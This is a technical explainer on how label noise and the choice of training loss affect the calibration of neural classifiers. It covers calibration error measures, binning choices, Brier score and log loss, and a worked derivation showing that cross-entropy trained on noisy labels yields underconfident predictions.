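# Calibration of Neural Classifiers Trained on Noisy Labels: How the Choice of Loss Affects Confidence

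## Confidence, calibration and wrong labels

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. The classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, four in five of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or programs, and some of those labels are wrong. Wrong labels distort the probabilities, sometimes while barely reducing the classifier's accuracy. The direction and size of the distortion depend on the loss, the formula that scores the classifier during training.

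The distortion matters wherever someone acts on the probability. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical imaging systems that pass low-confidence images to a physician. If the confidence is too high, a wrong diagnosis can go unreviewed. If it is too low, physicians spend time reviewing images that the system classified correctly.

### From scores to confidence

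The last layer of a network with K classes produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all K results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

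Softmax outputs always look like probabilities, since they are positive and add up to one. But softmax doesn't guarantee that a class with an output of 0.67 is the right one 67% of the time, because that depends on training.

During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 for that label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The calculation uses the recorded label even when it is wrong, so the loss is high when the network confidently predicts the true class of a mislabelled example.

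A large network can memorize individual training examples, so its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on new inputs. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled examples out of training. They use one part, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and another, the test set, for the final measurement.

### Two definitions of calibration

The most common definition of calibration considers only the predicted class. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, such a classifier is expected to get 80 of 100 predictions right when its confidence in each is 0.8. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence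 is lower.

A stricter definition of calibration covers the whole vector of probabilities. Among all inputs for which the network outputs the same vector, say (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first class must be the true one 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows why the difference can matter, using a classifier for an autonomous vehicle as an example. Two outputs both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". Checking only the top class does not distinguish these outputs, although a driver would respond to them differently.

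They also construct a three-class model that passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one. Its outputs are the six possible orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, all equally frequent. Averaged over the six, the predicted class is correct 60% of the time, which matches the model's confidence of 0.6. But when the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3, so the class given a probability of 0.1 never occurs. Elsewhere the predicted class is correct only half the time, and the errors cancel in the average. With two classes, the two definitions are equivalent.

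Under either definition, calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 images correctly, with a confidence of 0.99 on each, is accurate but overconfident by nine percentage points. Guo and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while the older network's confidence was close to its accuracy. The training loss alone can cause such a difference in calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) compares two binary classifiers trained with different losses. Their accuracies are 83.8% and 83.4%, and the second is clearly better calibrated.

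The reverse case is a classifier that ignores its input. If ten classes are equally common and the network gives each a probability of 0.1 for every input, its probabilities are correct under both definitions, but its answer is right only one time in ten. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classification problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models, of which this is the least informative. A calibration figure therefore means little without the accuracy.

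### Where wrong labels come from

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, remains the standard benchmark for image classifiers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that an ImageNet picture's label typically comes from the search query that retrieved it, and they attribute many of the dataset's problems to minimally trained crowd workers. Their trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The researchers make no claim about the much larger training set.

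Even the error rate is uncertain, because it depends on who checks the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of labels are wrong under this new annotation, excluding unsure cases, and 15.7% under an older one. The two annotations agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. Some of the disagreement presumably concerns images that allow more than one answer, which is a different problem from error. The same study reports an error rate of 0.8% on the test set of CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark with ten classes.

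Datasets that nobody has cleaned can have far more wrong labels. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) lists estimates from 8% wrong labels in ANIMAL-10N, where students labelled pictures of easily confused animals, to 38.5% in Clothing1M, whose labels are keywords from the text around pictures on shopping websites. In medicine, Penso attributes wrong labels to ambiguous images, physicians who disagree about the same image, and software that extracts labels from radiology reports.

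Held-out data also contain label errors, which make correct predictions count as mistakes. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and found 1,892 images that all of them misclassified according to the original labels. Of the ones for which the new annotation gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label.

### Three kinds of label noise

The usual model of label errors is the noise matrix T. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a label of class i appears in the data as class j, so each row sums to one. The noise rate ω is the probability that a label is replaced by a different one.

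- Symmetric noise sends a wrong label to each of the other K − 1 classes with equal probability. The diagonal entries of T are 1 − ω and all others are ω/(K − 1).
- Class-dependent noise has a matrix with unequal entries. Experimenters often mimic it by turning some of the labels of one class into those of a similar class, for example from cat to dog or from deer to horse.
- Input-dependent noise varies from one input to the next, even within a class, so that no single matrix describes it. A clear photograph of a cat has a lower risk of a wrong label than a dark one.

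*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) uses a restricted form of input-dependent noise, in which the noise rate ω(x) may change with the input x but wrong labels are still spread evenly over the other classes. Symmetric noise is the special case in which the rate is the same for every input.

Real labeling errors are more likely between similar classes. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it. This error is much more likely than the label "barbershop". Li and Zhu therefore consider symmetric noise unrealistic, but it remains a baseline for testing because it is easy to generate. The example below uses it because it allows exact calculations by hand. Results for symmetric noise may not hold for other kinds of noise and need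 to be checked there.

### Two conventions for the noise rate

A noise rate of 40% can mean different things in different papers. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out that earlier work defines symmetric noise in two ways. The first, which we use here, gives the probability ω that a label is replaced with a different one. The second, used in *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022), gives the probability ε that a label is redrawn at random from all K classes, which may return the right label. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) give the conversion in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. In our notation, it is ω = ε(K − 1)/K.

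| | Different label (ω) | Random redraw (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the label stays right | 1 − ω | 1 − ε + ε/K |
| Probability of each wrong class | ω/(K − 1) | ε/K |
| Wrong labels at a stated rate of 40%, ten classes | 40% | 36% |
| Wrong labels at a stated rate of 40%, two classes | 40% | 20% |

The gap is a factor of two with two classes and shrinks as the number of classes grows. Printed formulas sometimes mix the conventions. In Penso's matrix for the different-label version, the off-diagonal entries are ε/k instead of ε/(k − 1), where k is the number of classes, so each row sums to less than one. Summing a row is a quick way to catch such errors before copying a formula into code.

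### What the noise does to the probabilities

Write g for the clean posterior, the vector of true class probabilities given the input, and g̃ for the noisy posterior, the vector of probabilities of the recorded label given the same input. Under symmetric noise a recorded label of class j can arise in two ways. Either the true class is j and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ω) g(j), or the true class is another one and the error happened to land on j, which has probability (1 − g(j)) ω/(K − 1). Adding the two and collecting terms gives the formula that Olmin and Lindsten state for the whole vector:

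g̃ = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g + ω/(K − 1)

where the last term is added to every class. In words, the noise shrinks all the true probabilities by the same factor and then raises them all by the same amount. In the redraw convention the formula becomes g̃ = (1 − ε) g + ε/K, a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform guess.

Suppose a problem has ten classes and an input has the clean posterior g = (0.7, 0.3, 0, ..., 0). The input could be a blurred photograph of a kind that shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. If symmetric noise replaces 40% of the labels, then ω = 0.4. The factor in front of g is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556, and the added term is 0.4/9 = 0.044.

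| | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean posterior g | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Noisy posterior g̃ | 0.433 | 0.211 | 0.044 |

The cat is still the most probable class, but its lead has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.22. Symmetric noise preserves the order of the classes when ω is below (K − 1)/K, here 0.9, because the factor in front of g is then positive. Picking the most probable class from g̃ therefore gives the same answer as picking it from g. Class-dependent noise can change the order. If 40% of the cat labels became "dog" and all dog labels stayed the same, the recorded label for this input would be "cat" with probability 0.42 and "dog" with probability 0.58.

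A network that gives the cat 0.43 makes the best possible prediction for this input, but it is underconfident by 27 points, because on inputs like this one the prediction is correct 70% of the time. The standard way to correct confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T > 0, the temperature (unrelated to the noise matrix, despite the letter). A temperature above one lowers the confidence and a temperature below one raises it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that one usually chooses the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data, and that the predicted class never changes because the logits keep their order. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.5% to 1.3%. However, a single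 temperature may not calibrate the whole vector. In the example, a temperature of about 0.57 would calibrate the top class by raising the cat from 0.43 to 0.70, but the dog would end up at 0.20 instead of 0.30 and the other eight classes would share the remaining 0.10. Finding that temperature also takes held-out labels that one can trust.

For this input, the calibrated confidence is 0.70, but the frequency of "cat" in the training labels is 0.43. It helps to know before training whether a given loss will lead the network to output 0.70, 0.43 or another value.

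## How to measure calibration when the test labels can be trusted

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a confidence of 0.43 is too low. Measuring calibration therefore requires collecting many predictions with similar confidence and counting how many are correct. Because this count depends on correct labels, the procedure below assumes a test set with clean labels, even if the training labels are noisy. Methods for noisy test labels come later.

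### From a diagram to a number

The usual first step is a reliability diagram. We divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and group the test predictions by confidence. We then plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Predictions are calibrated in bins whose points lie on the diagonal, overconfident in bins whose points lie below it, and underconfident in bins whose points lie above it.

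Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 test predictions and states only three different confidences:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.023 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.050 |

The last column gives the standard error of each accuracy, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. The gap in the first row is four times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. The gap in the third row is no larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. A diagram without error bars doesn't show this difference.

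Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each marker at the mean confidence of its bin rather than at the bin's centre. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, give an example in which the bin from 0 to 0.1 has a mean prediction of 0.02 and a true frequency of 0.08. The gap is 0.06, but a marker at the bin's centre, 0.05, would make it look like 0.03.

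The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

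ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap, which is the overall mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. In the example, the mean confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.83, so the signed gap is only +1 point. The gap is small because the classifier is overconfident on 600 predictions and underconfident on the other 400, and the errors nearly cancel.

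The size of the signed gap cannot exceed the ECE, and the two are equal when the errors in all bins are in the same direction. If they are close, a single temperature may correct most of the error. Here they are far apart, and a temperature that lowered the 0.95 confidence to 0.90 would also lower the 0.75, which is already too low.

### Choosing the bins

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the example had only two bins, split at 0.5, the upper one would hold 900 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.867. Most of the error inside it would cancel, and the ECE would drop from 5 points to 2. With a single bin, the ECE would be 1 point, the size of the signed gap. Because errors can cancel within wide bins, a binned ECE computed with unlimited data can understate the true calibration error but not overstate it.

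Small samples push the ECE up instead. In a perfectly calibrated bin with 25 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the share of correct answers differs from 0.8 by about 6 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 2,500 predictions in the bin, the average difference is only 0.6 points. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance differences add up across bins rather than cancel.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real image classifiers, generated artificial predictions from the curves, and compared the ECE of each sample with the true calibration error, which they could calculate. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it shrinks the measured advantage of the better-calibrated loss when two losses are compared.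 The bias also varies with the model's accuracy (*Calibration in One Go*, 2026), and models trained with different losses often differ in accuracy under label noise.

The most common choice is 15 bins of equal width, which makes results comparable with published ones and the diagram easy to read. But neural networks often make most of their predictions with very high confidence. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019), one or two bins then typically determine most of the ECE, while others are nearly empty.

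Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, avoid empty bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, they consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. Nixon and colleagues also found that rankings of recalibration methods were more consistent across different numbers of bins, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.37 for equal-width bins. However, a range of confidence with few predictions may end up in one wide bin, where errors can cancel. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out. It may also be smaller for networks trained on noisy labels if their confidences are lower and more varied.

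No number of bins is right for every test set. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number with the least bias grows with the sample, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which nobody knows in advance. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bins, and from these an optimal number. There are also two ways to let the data decide:

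- Roelofs and colleagues add equal-count bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Their reasoning is that a sensible classifier should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so a dip is probably chance. In a test on ten classifiers, this measure picked the best of three recalibration methods seven times, and the standard ECE three times.
- Kängsepp and colleagues use cross-validation. They compute the bin accuracies on one part of the test set and check how well they predict the outcomes in another, then keep the number of bins that predicts best.

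The number of bins matters most when the remaining calibration error is small. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured 117,702 image classifiers with between 5 and 500 bins. On CIFAR-10, the rankings with 15 and 100 bins had a correlation of 0.94 before temperature scaling but only 0.45 after it. After scaling, the ECE was also roughly twice as high with 100 bins as with 15. A sensible default is to use 15 equal-count bins, then repeat the calculation with, say, 10 and 30 bins to check whether the ranking of the losses stays the same.

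A small test set gives an unreliable estimate of calibration error, however the bins are chosen. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that detecting a calibration error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, the error must exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. The signed gap is easier to estimate because it needs no bins, and its standard error is usually close to that of the accuracy. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test set with replacement many times and recomputes each measure, shows how much the results vary by chance.

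### Top class or every class

The ECE described so far uses only the probability of the predicted class. A class-wise error also covers the other probabilities. For each class, it bins all test inputs by the probability that the network gives to that class, and compares the average probability in each bin with how often that class is the true one. It then averages the result over the classes.

The table compares three networks on a hypothetical test set in which every input, like the earlier example, has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog. One network outputs the noisy posterior, one outputs the same probabilities after temperature scaling has raised the probability of cat to 0.70, and one outputs the clean posterior.

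| Output | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight | Top-class ECE | Class-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy posterior | 0.433 | 0.211 | 0.044 | 26.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Rescaled noisy posterior | 0.700 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Clean posterior | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the top-class ECE, the class-wise error can distinguish the last two networks, one of which understates the chance of a dog by a third. But for someone who acts only on the top class, it makes the first network look much better than it is, because it averages a large error for the cat with small errors for eight irrelevant classes. This dilution is far stronger with 1,000 classes. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

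They also give a reason to look beyond the top class when training labels are noisy. As they increased the noise, networks became less confident and the true class was more often ranked second or third. Top-class ECE then became a worse approximation of the calibration error over all the probabilities.

The evidence for class-wise measures is mixed. Tao and colleagues found that most calibration measures rank networks similarly, but class-wise ones agree less with the rest. On a version of ImageNet with very small images, the class-wise calibration error with equal-count bins was negatively correlated with the other measures. Some disagreement is natural because class-wise measures are meant to capture something different, but that doesn't easily explain a negative correlation. The likely cause is that nearly all the probabilities for a given class are close to zero and fill most of the bins,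 so the few large ones share a single wide bin.

The top-class ECE is the relevant measure when users act only on the confidence, for example by sending uncertain scans to a physician. A class-wise error with equal-width bins is worth adding when they also use the other probabilities, for example to rule out a dangerous second diagnosis. The strictest definition of calibration covers the whole vector of probabilities. It is rarely practical to test with bins, because too few inputs have similar vectors when there are many classes.

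### Measures without bins

Even with unlimited data, ECE is flawed because a tiny change in confidence can change it sharply. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions are correct and its confidence is always 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the correct predictions and falls to 0.499 on the wrong ones, each value has its own accuracy, 100% or 0%, and the exact ECE becomes 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses a construction of this kind to prove that ECE is discontinuous. Whether binning hides the jump depends on the bins. With 15 equal-width bins, 0.499 and 0.501 share a bin and the ECE stays at zero, but with ten bins the boundary lies at 0.5 and the ECE jumps.

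The smooth calibration error removes the jump. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, define it for a yes-or-no outcome, which here is whether the predicted class is correct:

smCE = max over η of the average of (y − f) × η(f)

where f is the confidence, y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and η is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the confidence. The weight may not change faster than the confidence does, so two predictions whose confidences differ by 0.002 have nearly the same weight. Without this restriction the formula would give the exact ECE, and with a constant weight it would give the size of the signed gap.

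For the 1,000 predictions, the best weights are −1 at a confidence of 0.95, −0.8 at 0.75 and −0.5 at 0.45. They give a smooth calibration error of 0.030 − 0.012 − 0.0025 = 0.0155, or about 1.6 points. This lies between the signed gap of 1 point and the ECE of 5, because opposite errors at neighbouring confidences partly offset each other. A smooth calibration error is therefore not comparable with an ECE from another paper. Its advantage is its practical meaning. Błasiok and colleagues prove that it is small exactly when no gentle adjustment of the probabilities would lower the squared error much.

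*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) describes a related measure, SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with a moving average that gives nearby confidences more weight. An algorithm chooses the average's width. The accompanying Python package, relplot, draws the matching reliability diagram with a bootstrapped confidence band. In the paper's illustration, the binned ECE is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138.

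*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) addresses the upward bias. It shows that no method can estimate ECE accurately for every distribution, however large the sample. The paper's alternative, rankECE, sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each prediction's error (y − f) by the next one's, and averages the products. If the classifier is calibrated, the errors average zero at every confidence, and so do the products, which removes the usual cause of the upward bias. RankECE approximates the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so its square root can be compared with an ECE.

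These refinements may make little difference for ordinary image classifiers. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) finds that binned ECE closely tracks a smoothed version on pretrained models. Smooth measures are most useful when two losses have almost the same ECE, or when the ranking of the losses changes with the choice of bins. None of them shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the signed gap is still necessary.

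### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and the log loss are computed directly from each prediction, without bins. The log loss is the average cross-entropy on the test set. The Brier score sums, over the classes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both are strictly proper, which means their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

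On the imagined test set of cats and dogs, the expected log loss is 1.05 for the noisy posterior, 0.74 for the rescaled version and 0.61 for the clean posterior. The Brier scores, in the same order, are 0.51, 0.43 and 0.42. Both scores penalize the wrong probability for the dog, which the top-class ECE misses.

The Brier score also shows how calibration relates to the rest of a classifier's performance. To keep the arithmetic simple, apply it only to the question of whether the predicted class is correct. For a group of predictions with confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared error is

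(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the confidence is exactly right, and it is small when the group's accuracy is close to 0 or 1. For the 1,000 predictions, the weighted averages of the two terms are 0.0025 and 0.1270, so the score is 0.1295.

The second part splits further. If the classifier could not tell easy cases from hard ones, all groups would have the overall accuracy of 0.83, and the remaining uncertainty would be 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411. The actual figure is lower by 0.0141, which is the variance of the group accuracies around 0.83. This is the credit for separating cases:

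Brier score = miscalibration − separation + overall uncertainty = 0.0025 − 0.0141 + 0.1411 = 0.1295

The split is exact when all predictions in a group have the same confidence. Bins that mix different confidences leave a small remainder.

ECE measures only the first of the three parts, so a classifier can have a perfect ECE and no separation. If the example classifier stated a confidence of 0.83 for every prediction, its ECE would fall from 5 points to zero and its accuracy would stay the same, but users could no longer use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score would rise from 0.1295 to 0.1411, and the log loss for the same yes-or-no question would rise from 0.43 to 0.46.

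Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a widely used image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images, used that accuracy as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
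|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.4 points | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6 points | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| The same for every image | 85.1% | 0.2 points | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless method wins easily if we compare only accuracy and ECE. SmoothECE is also 0.2 points, so it does not help. Only the log loss and the Brier score reveal the problem. The case is artificial, but a network whose training has collapsed can also reach an ECE near zero. Less extreme conflicts between measures arise in normal research. *JUCAL* (2026) reports experiments that combine the outputs of several networks, in which one method came second overall on the other measures but was among the worst on ECE.

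The log loss penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. It has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the true class has a predicted probability of zero, which happened with two of the other recalibration methods that Chidambaram and Ge tested. Because the Brier score cannot exceed 2, a few confident mistakes can dominate the log loss while hardly changing the Brier score. The log loss is therefore better for detecting such mistakes in applications where they do serious harm, while the Brier score is more stable for comparisons.

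Neither score can replace ECE, because both measure calibration and separation together. If a network trained with one loss is more accurate than a network trained with another, it may have a lower Brier score even though its confidences are less well calibrated.

### How ECE can miss a reversal

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, November 2026) shows why the signed gap matters under label noise. Khan and Misri trained Laya, a model that reads a message and a multiple-choice question, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each possible answer a probability. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels, as well as 1,065 test items.

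The researchers replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. They trained four models on clean labels but only one for each kind and level of noise. The first three noisy runs used symmetric noise. In the last, each wrong label was the one that the models trained on clean labels most often confused with the correct label.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE |
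|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1 points |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4 points |
| 20% confusable answers | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9 points |

At 10% noise, the mean confidence fell by 11 points and the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but neither accuracy nor ECE showed any harm from the wrong labels. Someone who saw only the ECE might raise the temperature, the usual remedy for overconfidence, and make the calibration error worse. At 40% noise, the ECE and the size of the signed gap are almost equal, so the model was underconfident at nearly every level of confidence.

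The two runs with 20% noise have nearly the same mean confidence. The signed gap is smaller for confusable answers mainly because accuracy is lower, so the smaller gap is not really an improvement. This is another reason to read calibration figures alongside accuracy.

The study cannot show how much of the underconfidence comes from the training loss. Laya's training program fits temperatures on a held-out 10% of the training examples, and in the noisy runs those examples included wrong labels too. Training and temperature fitting therefore both push the confidence towards the rate at which predictions match the noisy labels. At 40% noise, a model that is right 78% of the time would match such labels only about half the time, which is close to the mean confidence of 54%. Fitting the temperatures on clean examples, or reporting the results without temperature scaling, would have separated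 the two causes.

The exact figures are uncertain, because the study had only one run per noise level. The reversal is more certain, since all four noisy runs were underconfident and the shift at 10% noise is about ten times the standard error of the accuracy. The test labels are also imperfect. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of them, but the signed gap at 10% noise would still be negative even if every dispute lowered the accuracy. The results may not carry over to human labels or other losses, because the study used neither.

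### What a comparison of losses should report

These items make it possible to judge whether one loss gives better confidences than another under label noise:

- **Clean test labels.** State who checked the labels and how many test examples there are. All losses need the same test set, because the bias of ECE depends on its size.
- **Accuracy beside ECE.** Give the type and number of bins, and say whether the ECE covers the top class or all classes.
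- **The signed gap.** A reliability diagram with error bars adds where along the range of confidence the error lies.
- **Log loss and Brier score.** If a loss has a lower ECE but worse scores than its rival, check whether its confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones.
- **Several seeds.** The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two of Khan and Misri's clean runs on the same number of examples had ECEs of 5.3 and 3.0 points. A difference of one or two points between single runs therefore proves nothing.
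- **Results before and after temperature scaling.** Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a network's ECE rank before scaling and its rank afterwards. A loss that looks better without scaling may lose its advantage after this cheap correction. The temperature should come from clean examples outside the test set, and its value belongs in the report, since a value below one is a sign of underconfidence.

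## Training with cross-entropy or another proper loss

Cross-entropy is the default loss for training classifiers. For the blurred photograph in the running example, it leads a network towards a confidence of 0.43 rather than 0.70. The squared loss used in the Brier score does the same, because both losses are strictly proper.

### The prediction with the lowest expected loss

For a given input, let q be the vector of probabilities with which each label occurs. A loss is proper if, for every q, no prediction has a lower expected loss than q. It is strictly proper if q is always the only prediction with the lowest expected loss.

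A loss that is proper but not strictly proper can fail to determine the model's confidence. One example is the loss that is 1 when the predicted class differs from the label and 0 when it matches. If the label is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, every prediction that ranks "cat" first has an expected loss of 0.3, the lowest possible. The true probabilities are among these predictions, so the loss is proper. But confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 in "cat" have the same expected loss as the correct 0.7, so training with this loss does not favour the correct confidence.

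Cross-entropy has a single best prediction. The expected loss of a prediction f is −Σ q_k ln f_k. Subtracting the expected loss of q gives

Σ q_k ln(q_k/f_k) = −Σ q_k ln(f_k/q_k) ≥ −Σ q_k (f_k/q_k − 1) = 1 − Σ f_k ≥ 0

where the sums cover the classes with q_k above zero. The first inequality holds because ln t is never larger than t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Any f other than q therefore has a higher expected loss.

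For the squared loss, the expected value splits into two parts:

Σ (f_k − q_k)² + Σ q_k (1 − q_k)

The second part does not depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when f equals q.

### What the network learns from noisy labels

Neither derivation requires the labels to be correct. The vector q contains the frequencies of the labels in the training data, so with noisy labels it is the noisy posterior g̃. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the risk minimiser gives the cat a probability of 0.43. This is calibrated for the recorded labels but, as calculated earlier, underconfident by 27 percentage points for the true ones.

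The table compares the expected loss of three predictions for this input. As before, the rescaled prediction is the noisy posterior after temperature scaling has raised the probability of cat to 0.70.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy, recorded labels | Cross-entropy, true labels | Squared loss, recorded labels | Squared loss, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy posterior | 1.80 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
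| Rescaled noisy posterior | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Clean posterior | infinite | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The ranking reverses under both losses when they are computed on the recorded labels. The clean posterior has an infinite cross-entropy because it gives no probability to eight classes that together make up 36% of the recorded labels. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared loss therefore does not remove the underconfidence. Collecting more data with the same kind of noise doesn't help either, since it only brings the network's confidence closer to 0.43.

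### Three results on the noisy posterior

Olmin and Lindsten prove in general what the example shows for one input. Their results cover symmetric noise, whether its rate is constant or varies with the input as ω(x). The rate must be below (K − 1)/K for every input. They also assume that the noise has some effect, meaning that some inputs have both a nonzero noise rate and a non-uniform clean posterior.

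Proposition 3.1 concerns accuracy. If the classifier predicts the most probable class, g̃ and g have the same decision boundaries. The earlier argument about the order of the classes applies at each input separately, so it also holds when the noise rate varies between inputs.

According to proposition 3.2, the average entropy of g̃ is higher than that of g. Entropy, the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself, measures how uncertain the label is. In the example, entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.80. The proof treats g̃ as a mixture of g and the uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy.

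Higher entropy does not by itself imply poor calibration, since a vaguer prediction can still be calibrated. Proposition 3.3 supplies the missing result: g̃ is not calibrated for the true labels. For the most probable class M, the formula for g̃ gives

g(M) − g̃(M) = ω (K g(M) − 1)/(K − 1)

This gap is never negative, because the most probable of K classes has a probability of at least 1/K. The risk minimiser is therefore underconfident wherever the noise has an effect, most of all on the clearest inputs. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, the gap is 13 points for an input whose top class has a true probability of 0.4, 27 points at 0.7, and 40 points at 1, where confidence reaches its maximum of 0.60.

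If the noise rate is the same everywhere, the confidences are too low but still rank the inputs correctly. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of its scans to a physician would therefore pick the same scans as with the clean posterior. But if it sent every scan with a confidence below 0.7, and the noise kept all confidences below that threshold, it would send all its scans.

Ranking predictions by confidence can fail when the label noise rate varies between inputs. For example, suppose a set of dark photographs all show cats but 40% of their labels are wrong, while a set of clear photographs are all labeled correctly but only 60% show cats. Both sets get a confidence of 0.60 for "cat", although that prediction is always right for the dark photographs and wrong for 40% of the clear ones.

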